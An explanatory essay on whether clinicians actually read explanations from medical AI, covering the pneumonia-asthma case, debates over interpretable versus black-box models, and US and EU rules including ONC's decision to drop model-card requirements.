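Only part of the case for interpretable models depends on clinicians reading them. A doctor who never opens an explanation can't use it to correct a prediction, but a developer can still read the model before a hospital installs it, and an investigator can read it after a patient is harmed. *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) describes transparency as a relationship between an algorithm and its users, so a model could be transparent to its auditors but not to the doctors who act on its output.

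People usually defend interpretable models by claiming that explanations help clinicians adopt a model, catch its errors, add their own knowledge and answer for their decisions. Some of these claims combine several arguments that depend on different people reading the explanations.

| Argument for interpretability | Who has to read the model | Effect if clinicians don't read it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can find false patterns before anyone uses the model | Developers or auditors, once | None |
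| Clinicians can spot a bad input for one patient | The clinician on duty | Defeats the argument |
| Clinicians can add facts that the model lacks | The clinician, at least once | Weakens it, though training could fill the gap |
| Trainees can learn from the model | The trainee | Defeats it |
| Clinicians will adopt a model they can understand | Possibly nobody | Weakens it |
| Patients can contest a decision | The patient, an adviser or an appeal panel | None |
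| Investigators can work out what went wrong | The investigator | None |
| A doctor can justify her own decision | The doctor, before she decides | Defeats it |

### The asthma error in the pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting whether a patient with pneumonia would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for people at low risk, safer. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, they ranked a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

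The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable if-then rules. In one rule, patients with a history of asthma looked less likely to die because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care.

Nobody had seen this pattern in the neural networks. The researchers inferred that if the rules contained it, the networks must contain it too. They knew several ways to remove it, such as deleting asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive more aggressive treatment and therefore look safe to send home. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

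Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of the project's patients and fitted an additive model of the kind that the doctors in Münster reviewed. The model had a graph for each of 46 features and a map for each of ten pairs of features. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Because each graph adds a number to the patient's log-odds of death, a person can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

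Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's log-odds are −2.2, a risk of about 10%, and that asthma contributes −0.5. Deleting the asthma graph raises the log-odds to −1.7 and the risk to 15%. Redrawing it so that asthma adds 0.5 raises the risk to 23%. It's hard to tell from the data which figure is right, because they probably include few asthma patients who went without intensive treatment. Someone reading the model can see the problem, but needs medical judgement to fix it.

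The new model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s project had missed this. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later talk about the same work, explains that the rule-based system had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, although the researchers believe the neural network had learned both patterns.

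Developers could compromise by using a readable model to find and fix problems in the data before installing the black box, but they might miss some dangerous patterns. In this case, the readable rules revealed one such pattern, and fixing it would have left others in place. The evidence is incomplete, though, because the researchers are inferring what the old network had learned.

A defender of black boxes could reply that the model had made no error, since it correctly predicted who would die given the care that hospitals normally provided. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the unrepaired model correct for a health insurer but in need of repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. The mistake was in the intended use, but the usual accuracy tests would not have revealed it, because the asthma patients in the test data had received the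 same intensive care as those in the training data. A clinical trial might have revealed it, but would have endangered any asthma patients sent home because of the model's predictions.

The people building the model found the error, and they had to find it only once, so no bedside doctor had to read anything. If an audit took 40 hours and the hospital then used the model for 10,000 patients, that would be about 14 seconds per patient. By contrast, when a clinician reads an explanation, the benefit to that one patient has to justify the time.

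The asthma case is a single example, and the researchers who describe it also developed the type of model it supports. Someone had to know enough medicine to find the asthma pattern suspicious, and most unexpected patterns are less obvious. The Münster doctors read their curves fairly well but hardly agreed on which ones to keep.

A model's size also limits auditing. In the same paper, Caruana and colleagues built a model of hospital readmission with 4,456 terms from 3,956 features. They displayed the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients, rather than trying to examine the whole model. At a minute per term, an auditor could read the pneumonia model in under an hour, but the readmission model would take 74 hours. An auditor who read only the largest terms could miss a dangerous pattern that affects few patients.

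### If medicine doesn't explain its drugs

Some critics argue that medicine has never needed this kind of understanding. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of the argument in 2019. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, and Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, both reply to it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Doctors reasonably use treatments that nobody can explain, provided there is good evidence that they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and the action of lithium on mood is still uncertain.
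2. Using a less accurate model puts patients' health at risk.
3. A preference for simpler models therefore needs evidence of some benefit that outweighs the risk. Without that evidence, London calls a blanket preference for them "simply a lethal prejudice".

Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, makes a similar argument in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). He says that doctors don't fully know how most of the 4,900 drugs they routinely prescribe work, and rely on randomised trials instead. He also compares medical models to weather forecasts, which people use without caring how forecasters produce them.

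Clinicians' failure to read explanations strengthens this argument because it removes one of the benefits that could make up for lower accuracy. Suppose a black box is wrong for 100 patients in 1,000 and a transparent model for 120. To make up the difference, clinicians would have to use the transparent model's workings to correct 20 of its 120 errors, or one in six, without overriding any correct predictions. If they read the workings for one patient in ten, chosen without regard to whether the model is right, they will see only about 12 of the errors, which is too few even if they correct them all. They could correct enough only if they read more often when the model was wrong, which is possible if errors tend to look surprising.

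Grote's main reply is that models differ from drugs in how reliably their results carry over to new settings. If a trial included the relevant kinds of patient, a drug's average effect often carries over to ordinary practice reasonably well. A model's accuracy may not carry over even to another hospital in the same city, because that hospital may use different cameras, label its data differently or treat a different population. Grote cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images taken at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

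The pneumonia model shows how reading could help here. In its training data, 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as zero, because nobody had measured it or staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A hospital that records everyone's actual heart rate would therefore give the model values absent from its training data. Caruana and colleagues discovered this because the heart-rate graph had an odd shape. A hospital's technical staff, or the committees that read model cards, could find such problems the same way before the hospital installs a model.

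But Grote concedes that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new places. A hospital could test a black box on its own recent patients without anyone understanding the model. The test would catch a general loss of accuracy but not the asthma problem, because the hospital's own asthma patients would have received intensive care too.

The same difficulty weakens Shah's weather analogy. A prediction of low risk can lead clinicians to change the treatment that made the risk low, whereas a forecast doesn't affect the weather. People also find out the next day whether a forecast was right, but the emergency physicians who received Sepsis Watch's warnings often never learned what had happened to the patient.

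### What a readable model costs in accuracy

London's second step matters only if transparent models are less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that they have to be. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as ages and test results, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to interpret the results helped her team find and correct faults in the data, which improved accuracy much more than the choice of method did.

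Caruana and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. The table gives each model's score on the ranking measure described above.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.3% | 75.2% |
| Additive model with pairs | 85.8% | 78.3% |
| Random forest | 84.6% | 76.7% |
| Boosted trees | 84.9% | 78.4% |

The additive model did as well as the black boxes on both tasks. Logistic regression, the simplest method, was about three points behind the best model on readmission. But the additive model needed thousands of terms to match the black boxes on readmission, so although it was transparent in principle, it was too long for anyone to read in full. Other comparisons in medicine have been less favourable to transparent models. For instance, the decision tree for liver disease was less accurate than the random forest.

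Grote doubts that a regression or a decision tree could match deep learning at reading scans, and thinks a compromise is more realistic. His example is a neural network for mammograms that compares the edge of a lump with examples that radiologists have marked. It scored about seven points below the radiologists' 91% on the same kind of ranking measure. Grote says it is unclear how the network would compare with an unconstrained one, or whether it reduces doctors' errors. He still prefers a model whose behaviour people understand and can expect to be stable over one that performs very well in some conditions and fails badly in others, though he admits that this preference may be a value judgement.

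Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Neither proposal requires clinicians to read anything. If two models are equally accurate, London's objection doesn't apply, and the interpretable one is preferable simply because it gives developers a chance to find an asthma-type error. If the black box is clearly better, the choice depends on how likely such errors are and how much harm they would do, and nobody has good figures for either.

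One of Rudin's arguments is that models with few inputs leave less room for typing mistakes, an advantage that would remain even if nobody looked at the calculation. COMPAS, a score that American judges use, requires more than 130 inputs. If each had a 1% chance of containing a mistake, about 73% of completed forms would contain at least one, compared with 3% for a score with three inputs. The advantage is smaller in hospitals where software copies most values from the record, and a mistake in one of three inputs will usually matter more than a mistake in one of 130.

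### What doctors will accept

Developers often skip these questions and say that doctors won't use a model they can't understand. Lipton (2017) caricatured his own field for this in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, complaining that machine-learning researchers constantly invoked doctors' demands but few had asked doctors what they wanted. Papers sometimes offered an attractive picture as proof that a model was interpretable.

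Lipton also wanted researchers to ask whether any model of this kind could meet the demand. In his example, if people insist that whoever decides on a loan should understand what a loan is, no explanation of a statistical model will satisfy them. A similar problem arises in medicine when clinicians want to know what is causing a patient's high risk. Caruana and colleagues warn that their readable models describe correlations, and that a feature's graph can change if developers add or remove other features. A doctor could therefore read every term correctly and still not know what is causing the risk.

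He also criticized people who dismiss interpretability because humans can't explain their own decisions either. He observes that almost all of them sometimes ask other people to explain what they did.

Hatherley and colleagues offer a more careful version of the adoption argument. If clinicians prefer models they can interpret, they may not use a more accurate black box, and patients then won't benefit from it. This could justify building interpretable models even if the preference is only a prejudice. They also cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. Experts and people who find the algorithm opaque are especially prone to it.

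This argument requires only that having explanations available makes clinicians more willing to use a model, even if they don't read them. A doctor might accept a score because she knows she could check how it was calculated, even if she never does. But "the doctor just won't accept that" is false as a general claim, because hospitals have got clinicians to use black boxes without this kind of reassurance. The Sepsis Watch nurses came to trust their system without any explanations, and the clinicians interviewed about TREWS mostly trusted it for reasons other than its starred measurements. Neither system was compared with a transparent model, which might have done better still.

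Hatherley and colleagues argue that clinicians may be right to prefer interpretable models, because better predictions don't automatically lead to better health. Patients' outcomes depend on how doctors interpret and act on a model's output. They conclude that a less accurate model could produce better outcomes if doctors understood it better.

That is possible, but it requires clinicians to read the model, or at least to know it well from earlier use. The experiments so far give this claim little support. Explanations seldom clearly improved decisions, and people who could see the apartment model's weights corrected less for its worst errors. Most of these experiments tested post-hoc explanations, which Hatherley and colleagues don't defend, so their claim about transparent models remains largely untested.

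They also describe a study in which some pathologists wanted an AI mainly to draw their attention to suspicious regions of a slide. One said that it "doesn't have to be very accurate". Hatherley and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding can matter more than accuracy. The remark could equally mean that the pathologist would judge the region herself, and so might have no use for the model's reasons.

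### When the clinician does have to read

The arguments about individual patients depend most on clinicians reading the explanations. If the doctor doesn't look at the model's terms, they can't help her catch the faulty lactate sample, though she may catch it another way, such as through a call from the laboratory.

The argument about adding outside knowledge depends less on clinicians reading the explanation for each patient. A clinician can learn once, from a colleague or a training session, what a model such as CORONET leaves out, and apply that to every later patient. A short point score makes this easier because whoever prepares the training can see what it leaves out.

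Grote raises a related concern that trainees, who tend to defer to a model's output, may never become experts if they can't see how it relates to the findings. A readable score could teach a junior doctor which signs matter, but she'll learn no more than she would from a black box if she just copies the total into the notes.

Clinicians may lose nothing by ignoring post-hoc explanations. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods are unlikely to build trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when the decisions concern individual patients. Babic, Gerke and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They use the term "ersatz understanding" for when someone reads a simplified imitation of a black box and wrongly believes they understand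 the black box itself. A doctor with this false impression could be worse off than one who knows she doesn't understand the model.

Both papers are sometimes cited against interpretability in general, but Babic and colleagues explicitly exempt transparent models, whose explanation is the calculation itself, from their main criticism. They do think accuracy should usually come first when a black box performs better, as it may in detecting abnormal heart rhythms. They would rather regulators required well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, since most AI devices had reached the American market without one. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see what happens to the output, as the doctor with the doubtful lactate result could have done.

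Even an accurate explanation can make a clinician's decision worse. Shah describes a model that predicted deaths in hospital partly from visits by a priest. Because a priest's visit doesn't cause death, a doctor who saw it listed among the reasons might dismiss a correct prediction. Shah argues that if the model predicts a patient will die within 24 hours, the useful response is to call the family, and the doctor only needs to know that nine of the last ten such predictions were right to do that.

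The priest would interest a developer because someone had called him, so the staff presumably already knew that the patient was dying. A model that depends on such signs may score well in testing but give clinicians little new information. A line about the priest in an explanation could therefore mislead a doctor but help the person deciding whether the model is worth installing.

### Contesting a decision and investigating harm

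Sometimes a model's output determines who gets treatment. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital with too few dialysis machines that uses predicted kidney damage to decide who is eligible. They think the hospital should use a transparent model from the start, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because people have a claim to know in advance how the hospital will choose. Shah, who otherwise sees little need for explanations in medicine, would require them by law when automated decisions deny people loans, bail or places in health programmes.

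A patient who is refused dialysis could challenge a fact, such as an out-of-date blood test result, or a rule, such as the number of points given for age. Publishing the scoring system makes both challenges possible. A SHAP chart is less useful because it describes one prediction and doesn't state a rule the hospital has committed to. Most patients would need help to use either. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests, so a hospital shouldn't assume that an explanation designed for its doctors will also serve their patients.

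This argument doesn't depend on whether the doctor at the bedside read the score. Few patients would ever appeal, but a right of appeal can protect even those who never use it if it makes the hospital more careful about the rules it adopts.

Investigations work in a similar way. Suppose the patient with the faulty lactate sample suffers serious harm from aggressive treatment she did not need. An investigator can repeat the calculation without the lactate term and see how much the alarming score depended on the sample. This requires only the patient's inputs and the version of the score the hospital used that night.

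With a black box, the investigator could rerun the model with a normal lactate value, provided the hospital had kept the old version, and this might answer the question about lactate just as well. An unsuspected problem would be harder to find, because each test shows only the effect of the change the investigator thought to make. Babic and colleagues accept that mistakes are generally easier to trace in transparent models. They warn that post-hoc explanations can obscure mistakes, especially in systems that combine several black boxes, each with its own approximate explanation.

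Either kind of reconstruction shows what the model calculated, but not why the doctor accepted the figure. Clinicians told Tonekaboni et al. that explanations would help them justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, but a doctor can't honestly justify a decision with an explanation she never looked at. If she left the panel closed, the stored explanation may count against her, because it shows that she could have seen the doubtful lactate result with one click.

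## What do laws assume about clinicians checking a model's basis?

Laws on medical AI mostly require developers to make it possible to check a model's basis, but seldom require clinicians to do so. In the United States, some software is exempt from regulation as a medical device because a doctor can review the reasons for its advice. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can interpret and overrule them. Regulators have rarely asked how often anyone does either. One exception is ONC, the US federal office that sets standards for electronic health records, which asked about its own requirement for model cards. It dropped the requirement in October 2026, reportedly in part because clinicians rarely opened the cards during care.

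### The American test of independent review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision support that meets all of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
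- It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It enables her to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

The last condition concerns what the developer intends the software to allow. The invented infection score would probably meet it if the hospital's software displayed the three terms, but probably not if it displayed only "33%". The score's legal status would not depend on whether doctors looked at the terms.

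Software that reads X-rays or mammograms fails the condition about images, so it can't qualify for this exemption, however good its saliency map or other explanation is. Many of the experiments on explanations therefore tested tools that the FDA would regulate regardless of the explanation. The condition about independent review matters more for software that works from the patient's record, such as a tool that suggests a drug.

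The FDA's 2022 guidance interpreted the "basis" of a recommendation broadly. It recommended that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, intended patients, inputs, general logic, underlying data and validation results. Most of this would fit on a model card. The FDA also wanted the software to point out problems with an individual patient's data, such as missing or unexpected values. Such a warning might have helped the doctor with the faulty lactate sample. The guidance did not require a calculation that a person could repeat, so a well-documented black box could qualify in principle.

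The FDA did consider that clinicians might not check. Its 2022 guidance discussed automation bias, and kept software for time-critical decisions under regulation partly because clinicians in a hurry are more likely to accept the software's output. This was sensible because it didn't depend on persuading busy clinicians to read the explanations.

The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, mainly by changing the condition about recommendations. In 2022 it had expected exempt software to offer more than one option. It now tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026) describes the guidance as narrowing the FDA's oversight and argues that this makes transparency rules elsewhere more important.

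The change also makes independent review more important, because a doctor who is shown one suggested drug instead of three can accept it without having to choose. The exemption therefore assumes that access to the basis of a recommendation keeps people from relying on it too much. The experiments give that assumption little support. In the apartment-price experiments, for example, laypeople who could see the model's weights often followed its worst predictions more closely than people who couldn't.

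### The EU's duties to inform, oversee and explain

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Among the systems the Act allows on the market, "high-risk" ones face the strictest duties. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale, and AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including emergency patient triage and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services.

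Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its "deployer", usually the hospital or practice, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks. The instructions resemble a model card, although the article also mentions information that helps explain particular outputs, where the system can provide it.

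Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires the hospital to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

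Knowing that a model can be wrong may not do much to stop clinicians from accepting its errors. The doctors in the Pavia study knew that some predictions would be wrong and still accepted most of the wrong ones. A hospital could teach its staff about automation bias, give them the power to overrule the model, and see little change in how often they do.

Article 86 lets a person ask a hospital to explain a decision that significantly affects them, if the hospital relied on a high-risk AI system and the person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only uses listed in Annex III, so it usually would not apply to a patient whose doctor followed an ordinary diagnostic device. It might apply if a public hospital refused a patient dialysis because of an AI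 system's assessment.

| Provision | What must be possible | Who benefits directly | Does a clinician have to read an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption | Reviewing the basis of a recommendation | The health professional | No |
| Article 13 | Interpreting the output and using it appropriately | The hospital or practice | No |
| Article 14 | Understanding the system's limits and overriding it | The person overseeing it | No, but the hospital must assign someone competent |
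| Article 86 | Getting an explanation of a decision | The person affected | No, but the hospital must supply one on request |

The Act as adopted applied these duties to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The duties for AI medical devices do not yet apply under either timetable. Emergency triage systems are an Annex III use, so whether the duties already apply to them depends on whether the postponement took effect.

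### How model cards became a federal requirement

In 2012, before the current interest in AI, ONC began to require certified US health record software to show the source of its decision support, for example by citing a study. The US health department, HHS (2023), announced a much broader rule, HTI-1, on 13 December 2023. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the rule's provisions the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

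From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises them: who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs, and how its makers would maintain and monitor it. None of these attributes explained an individual patient's prediction. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

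Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Almost every non-federal acute care hospital and roughly three in four office-based physicians use such software, according to a federal report cited in a California Department of Justice (2026) letter about the later plan to drop the cards. A rule for certified software therefore reaches most American clinicians.

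According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the HTI-1 rule let developers display the source attributes directly, place them behind a further click, or link to them elsewhere, so clinicians would not necessarily see them. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!"

But ONC also intended hospitals to read the attributes. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* describes them as a way for organisations to evaluate whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. Under the regulation reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), "a limited set of identified users" activates the tools. In most hospitals, that would not include every doctor on a ward.

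ONC's estimate of the financial benefits also relied on hospitals. ONC predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis detection, because it expected hospitals that knew more about the available models to choose more sensitive ones. A hospital could gain that benefit by reading the cards before buying a model, even if no doctor opened one afterwards.

### ONC's case for dropping the cards

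On 29 December 2025, ONC proposed removing the requirement as part of a deregulatory rule called HTI-5 (Federal Register, 2025). One reason was that President Trump had revoked two of President Biden's executive orders, on racial equity and on safe AI, which ONC had cited when it adopted HTI-1. Trump had also ordered agencies to review actions taken under the AI order.

ONC also argued that the cards had not worked. Developers had told it that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with the attributes during care. It had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator has accessed, recorded, or modified" one, or that hospitals had removed deficient algorithms or tested them on local data because of the cards. ONC concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would help hospitals and clinicians decide whether to adopt or use a tool.

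ONC cited a lack of evidence but gave no figures for how often people opened the cards. Hospitals and developers hold the usage records and had little reason to publish them, so the lack of public evidence is consistent with people opening the cards often or never.

Elsewhere in the same proposal, ONC did use counts. It cited developers' test results for 2024 to show that clinicians routinely used a feature for merging records from different hospitals. Customers of Epic, a large developer of record software, had used the feature to reconcile 66 million medications and 40 million health problems. Those results could not have covered model cards, because the requirement for them took effect the following year. But they suggest that ONC could have asked developers for similar figures in 2025 before concluding that nobody was reading the cards.

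The report about clinicians came from a letter that the EHR Association, the developers' trade body, sent in April 2025, when the requirement had been in force for less than four months. The association's members would save money if the requirement ended, and EHR Association (2026) later welcomed the final rule, though without mentioning model cards. But the Dutch clinicians whom Mingels interviewed also doubted that they or their colleagues would find time to read this kind of document.

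ONC added that the rule was uneven because it applied to developers of certified record software but not to other companies that sold similar AI to hospitals. ONC lacked the authority to cover them all. This objection has some merit whether or not anybody reads the cards, but it could equally support extending the requirement, which Congress would probably have to do.

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026, and the Federal Register published it two days later. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ONC removed 14, revised seven and left 39 unchanged. ONC dropped much of its original plan but kept its proposed change to model cards, which takes effect on 28 December 2026.

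In the final rule's introduction, ONC says it aims to reduce the burden on developers, give developers and providers more flexibility, and support innovation. Nonalgorithmic reports the specific reasons for dropping the cards: clinicians rarely opened them during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The estimated saving of about $1.55 billion is for the entire rule, so it doesn't show what the cards cost.

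Clinicians' reading habits can't justify everything that ONC removed. Pennic explains that the final rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools and keep their risk practices up to date. A developer can monitor whether a model is becoming less accurate even if no doctor opens a card. The duty may have been expensive or duplicated other work, but those reasons for removing it don't depend on whether clinicians read the cards.

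Leaving safety to the FDA is also awkward, because the FDA exemption and ONC's policy rely on opposite expectations about what clinicians do. A tool can be exempt from FDA review because a clinician is able to examine its basis, while ONC stops requiring a display of much of that basis because clinicians don't examine it. The two are legally compatible, since a developer who wants the exemption still has to make independent review possible and may keep the card for that purpose.

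### What the objectors argued

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards. AMIA and the California Department of Justice argued against removal in detail in separate letters, both dated 27 February 2026.

AMIA, which represents more than 6,000 specialists in health information, argues that transparency mainly supports the committees that evaluate AI for a health system, and that these committees can then guide clinicians on how to use it. In AMIA's view, ONC had the wrong readers in mind. Health systems already request and review model cards when they consider a product. AMIA would have liked more standardisation, for example a public collection of cards that would make products easier to compare.

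AMIA partly concedes that clinicians might not always check how developers trained an AI tool. But its physician members had repeatedly said that they would not trust a tool without at least the opportunity to check. This reassurance makes patients safer only if someone competent has read the model card.

The letter is most convincing on timing. Developers had until the end of 2024 to comply, so ONC had less than a year of experience with the requirement when it proposed to drop it. A hospital that read a card in February 2025 might not have decided whether to buy the product by December, let alone published a study of the results. ONC had predicted that its $3 billion of savings would come over ten years. AMIA asks what literature review or evaluation ONC did before concluding that the cards had no effect. It also points out that developers had already paid to set up the system, so the main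 remaining cost was maintenance.

AMIA also worries that developers may charge extra for features that certification used to guarantee. A large university hospital could probably still get a detailed card by asking for one. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer people to evaluate a model without one.

The California Department of Justice draws on an inquiry into hospitals' use of commercial algorithms, which the state's attorney general began in August 2022. Many hospitals reported that they relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, and vendors often treated important details as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but had not checked whether the results were still biased.

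The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The coalition had since introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems.

These findings show that hospitals lack information and want it, but not that they used the cards once they had them. Members of a coalition devoted to health AI are also more likely than most people to care about transparency. Clinicians in many studies asked for explanations that then did little for them, and the same could be true of hospital committees. According to the letter, ONC should improve the cards if providers struggle with them. That is reasonable, but it would help only if the problem is the cards' content rather than a lack of interest.

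One of the letter's examples shows what a useful card might reveal. A 2019 study in *Science* examined an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to find patients who needed extra care. It used predicted healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients tended to have less access to care, so less was spent on their care, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. If a card had stated that the output was predicted cost, its readers would have had a chance to ask whether cost was a good stand-in for illness before any patient was affected. A clinician looking at one patient's score would have had much less reason to ask.

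Removing the cards may also make other laws harder to obey. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in healthcare, requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability. The California Department of Justice argues that this will be much harder for hospitals without the cards. In 2024, ONC similarly told clinicians that its new requirements would help them get the information they needed to comply. But it now reportedly cites the nondiscrimination rule as one of the safeguards that make its own requirement unnecessary.

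### Why an unopened card is different from an unread explanation

If the doctor on duty doesn't look at a patient's lactate term tonight, nobody else is likely to. But a model card is the same for every patient, so one careful reader can help them all.

For example, Sendak and colleagues' Model Facts label for a sepsis model includes a warning about intensive care. A hospital committee that reads it can ask technicians to switch the sepsis alert off in those wards. The doctors there then have no need to open the label, so a record of their clicks would not show anyone using it.

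An opening rate therefore means something different for a card than for explanations of individual alerts. In an invented example, a sepsis model produces 10,000 alerts a year, and six committee members read its card before the hospital buys it and again at the annual review. That makes 12 openings, or about one for every 800 alerts, but the card may still have been as useful as it could be. If doctors read the explanations of only 12 alerts, by contrast, the explanations could not have helped patients in the other 9,988 cases.

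For the same reason, the unopened cards are weak evidence about whether doctors would read a transparent model's terms. A doctor may see no point in checking a model's training data during a night shift and still want to know why it flagged her patient. The primary care clinicians in Jacobs and colleagues' study wanted to decide only once whether to trust a tool, so they would have had a use for a good card, but perhaps only when they first started using the tool.

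None of this proves that the cards were working. ONC's complaint covered administrators as well as doctors and nurses, and ONC rightly looked for signs that hospitals had rejected or tested algorithms because of the cards. AMIA says that health systems review model cards but gives no numbers, and the California inquiry began before the requirement existed. A survey could have settled much of this by counting the hospital committees that had turned down a product, restricted its use or tested it locally after reading its attributes.

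Records can show whether human review changes decisions. Nonalgorithmic describes WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If the clinicians reversed none of the AI's approvals, they approved about 58% of the requests it had not approved. The AI may have been referring cases it could not decide, so the 58% isn't necessarily an error rate. The clinicians were reviewing the requests, and may never have looked at how the model worked. The public knows that their review made a difference because Medicare kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to get them.

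From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them in its contract with the developer. Nonalgorithmic recommends doing so, and asking again whenever the developer updates the model. The hospital will also have to monitor the model's accuracy itself, because HTI-5 ends the federal certification requirement that developers manage the risk of the model becoming inaccurate.
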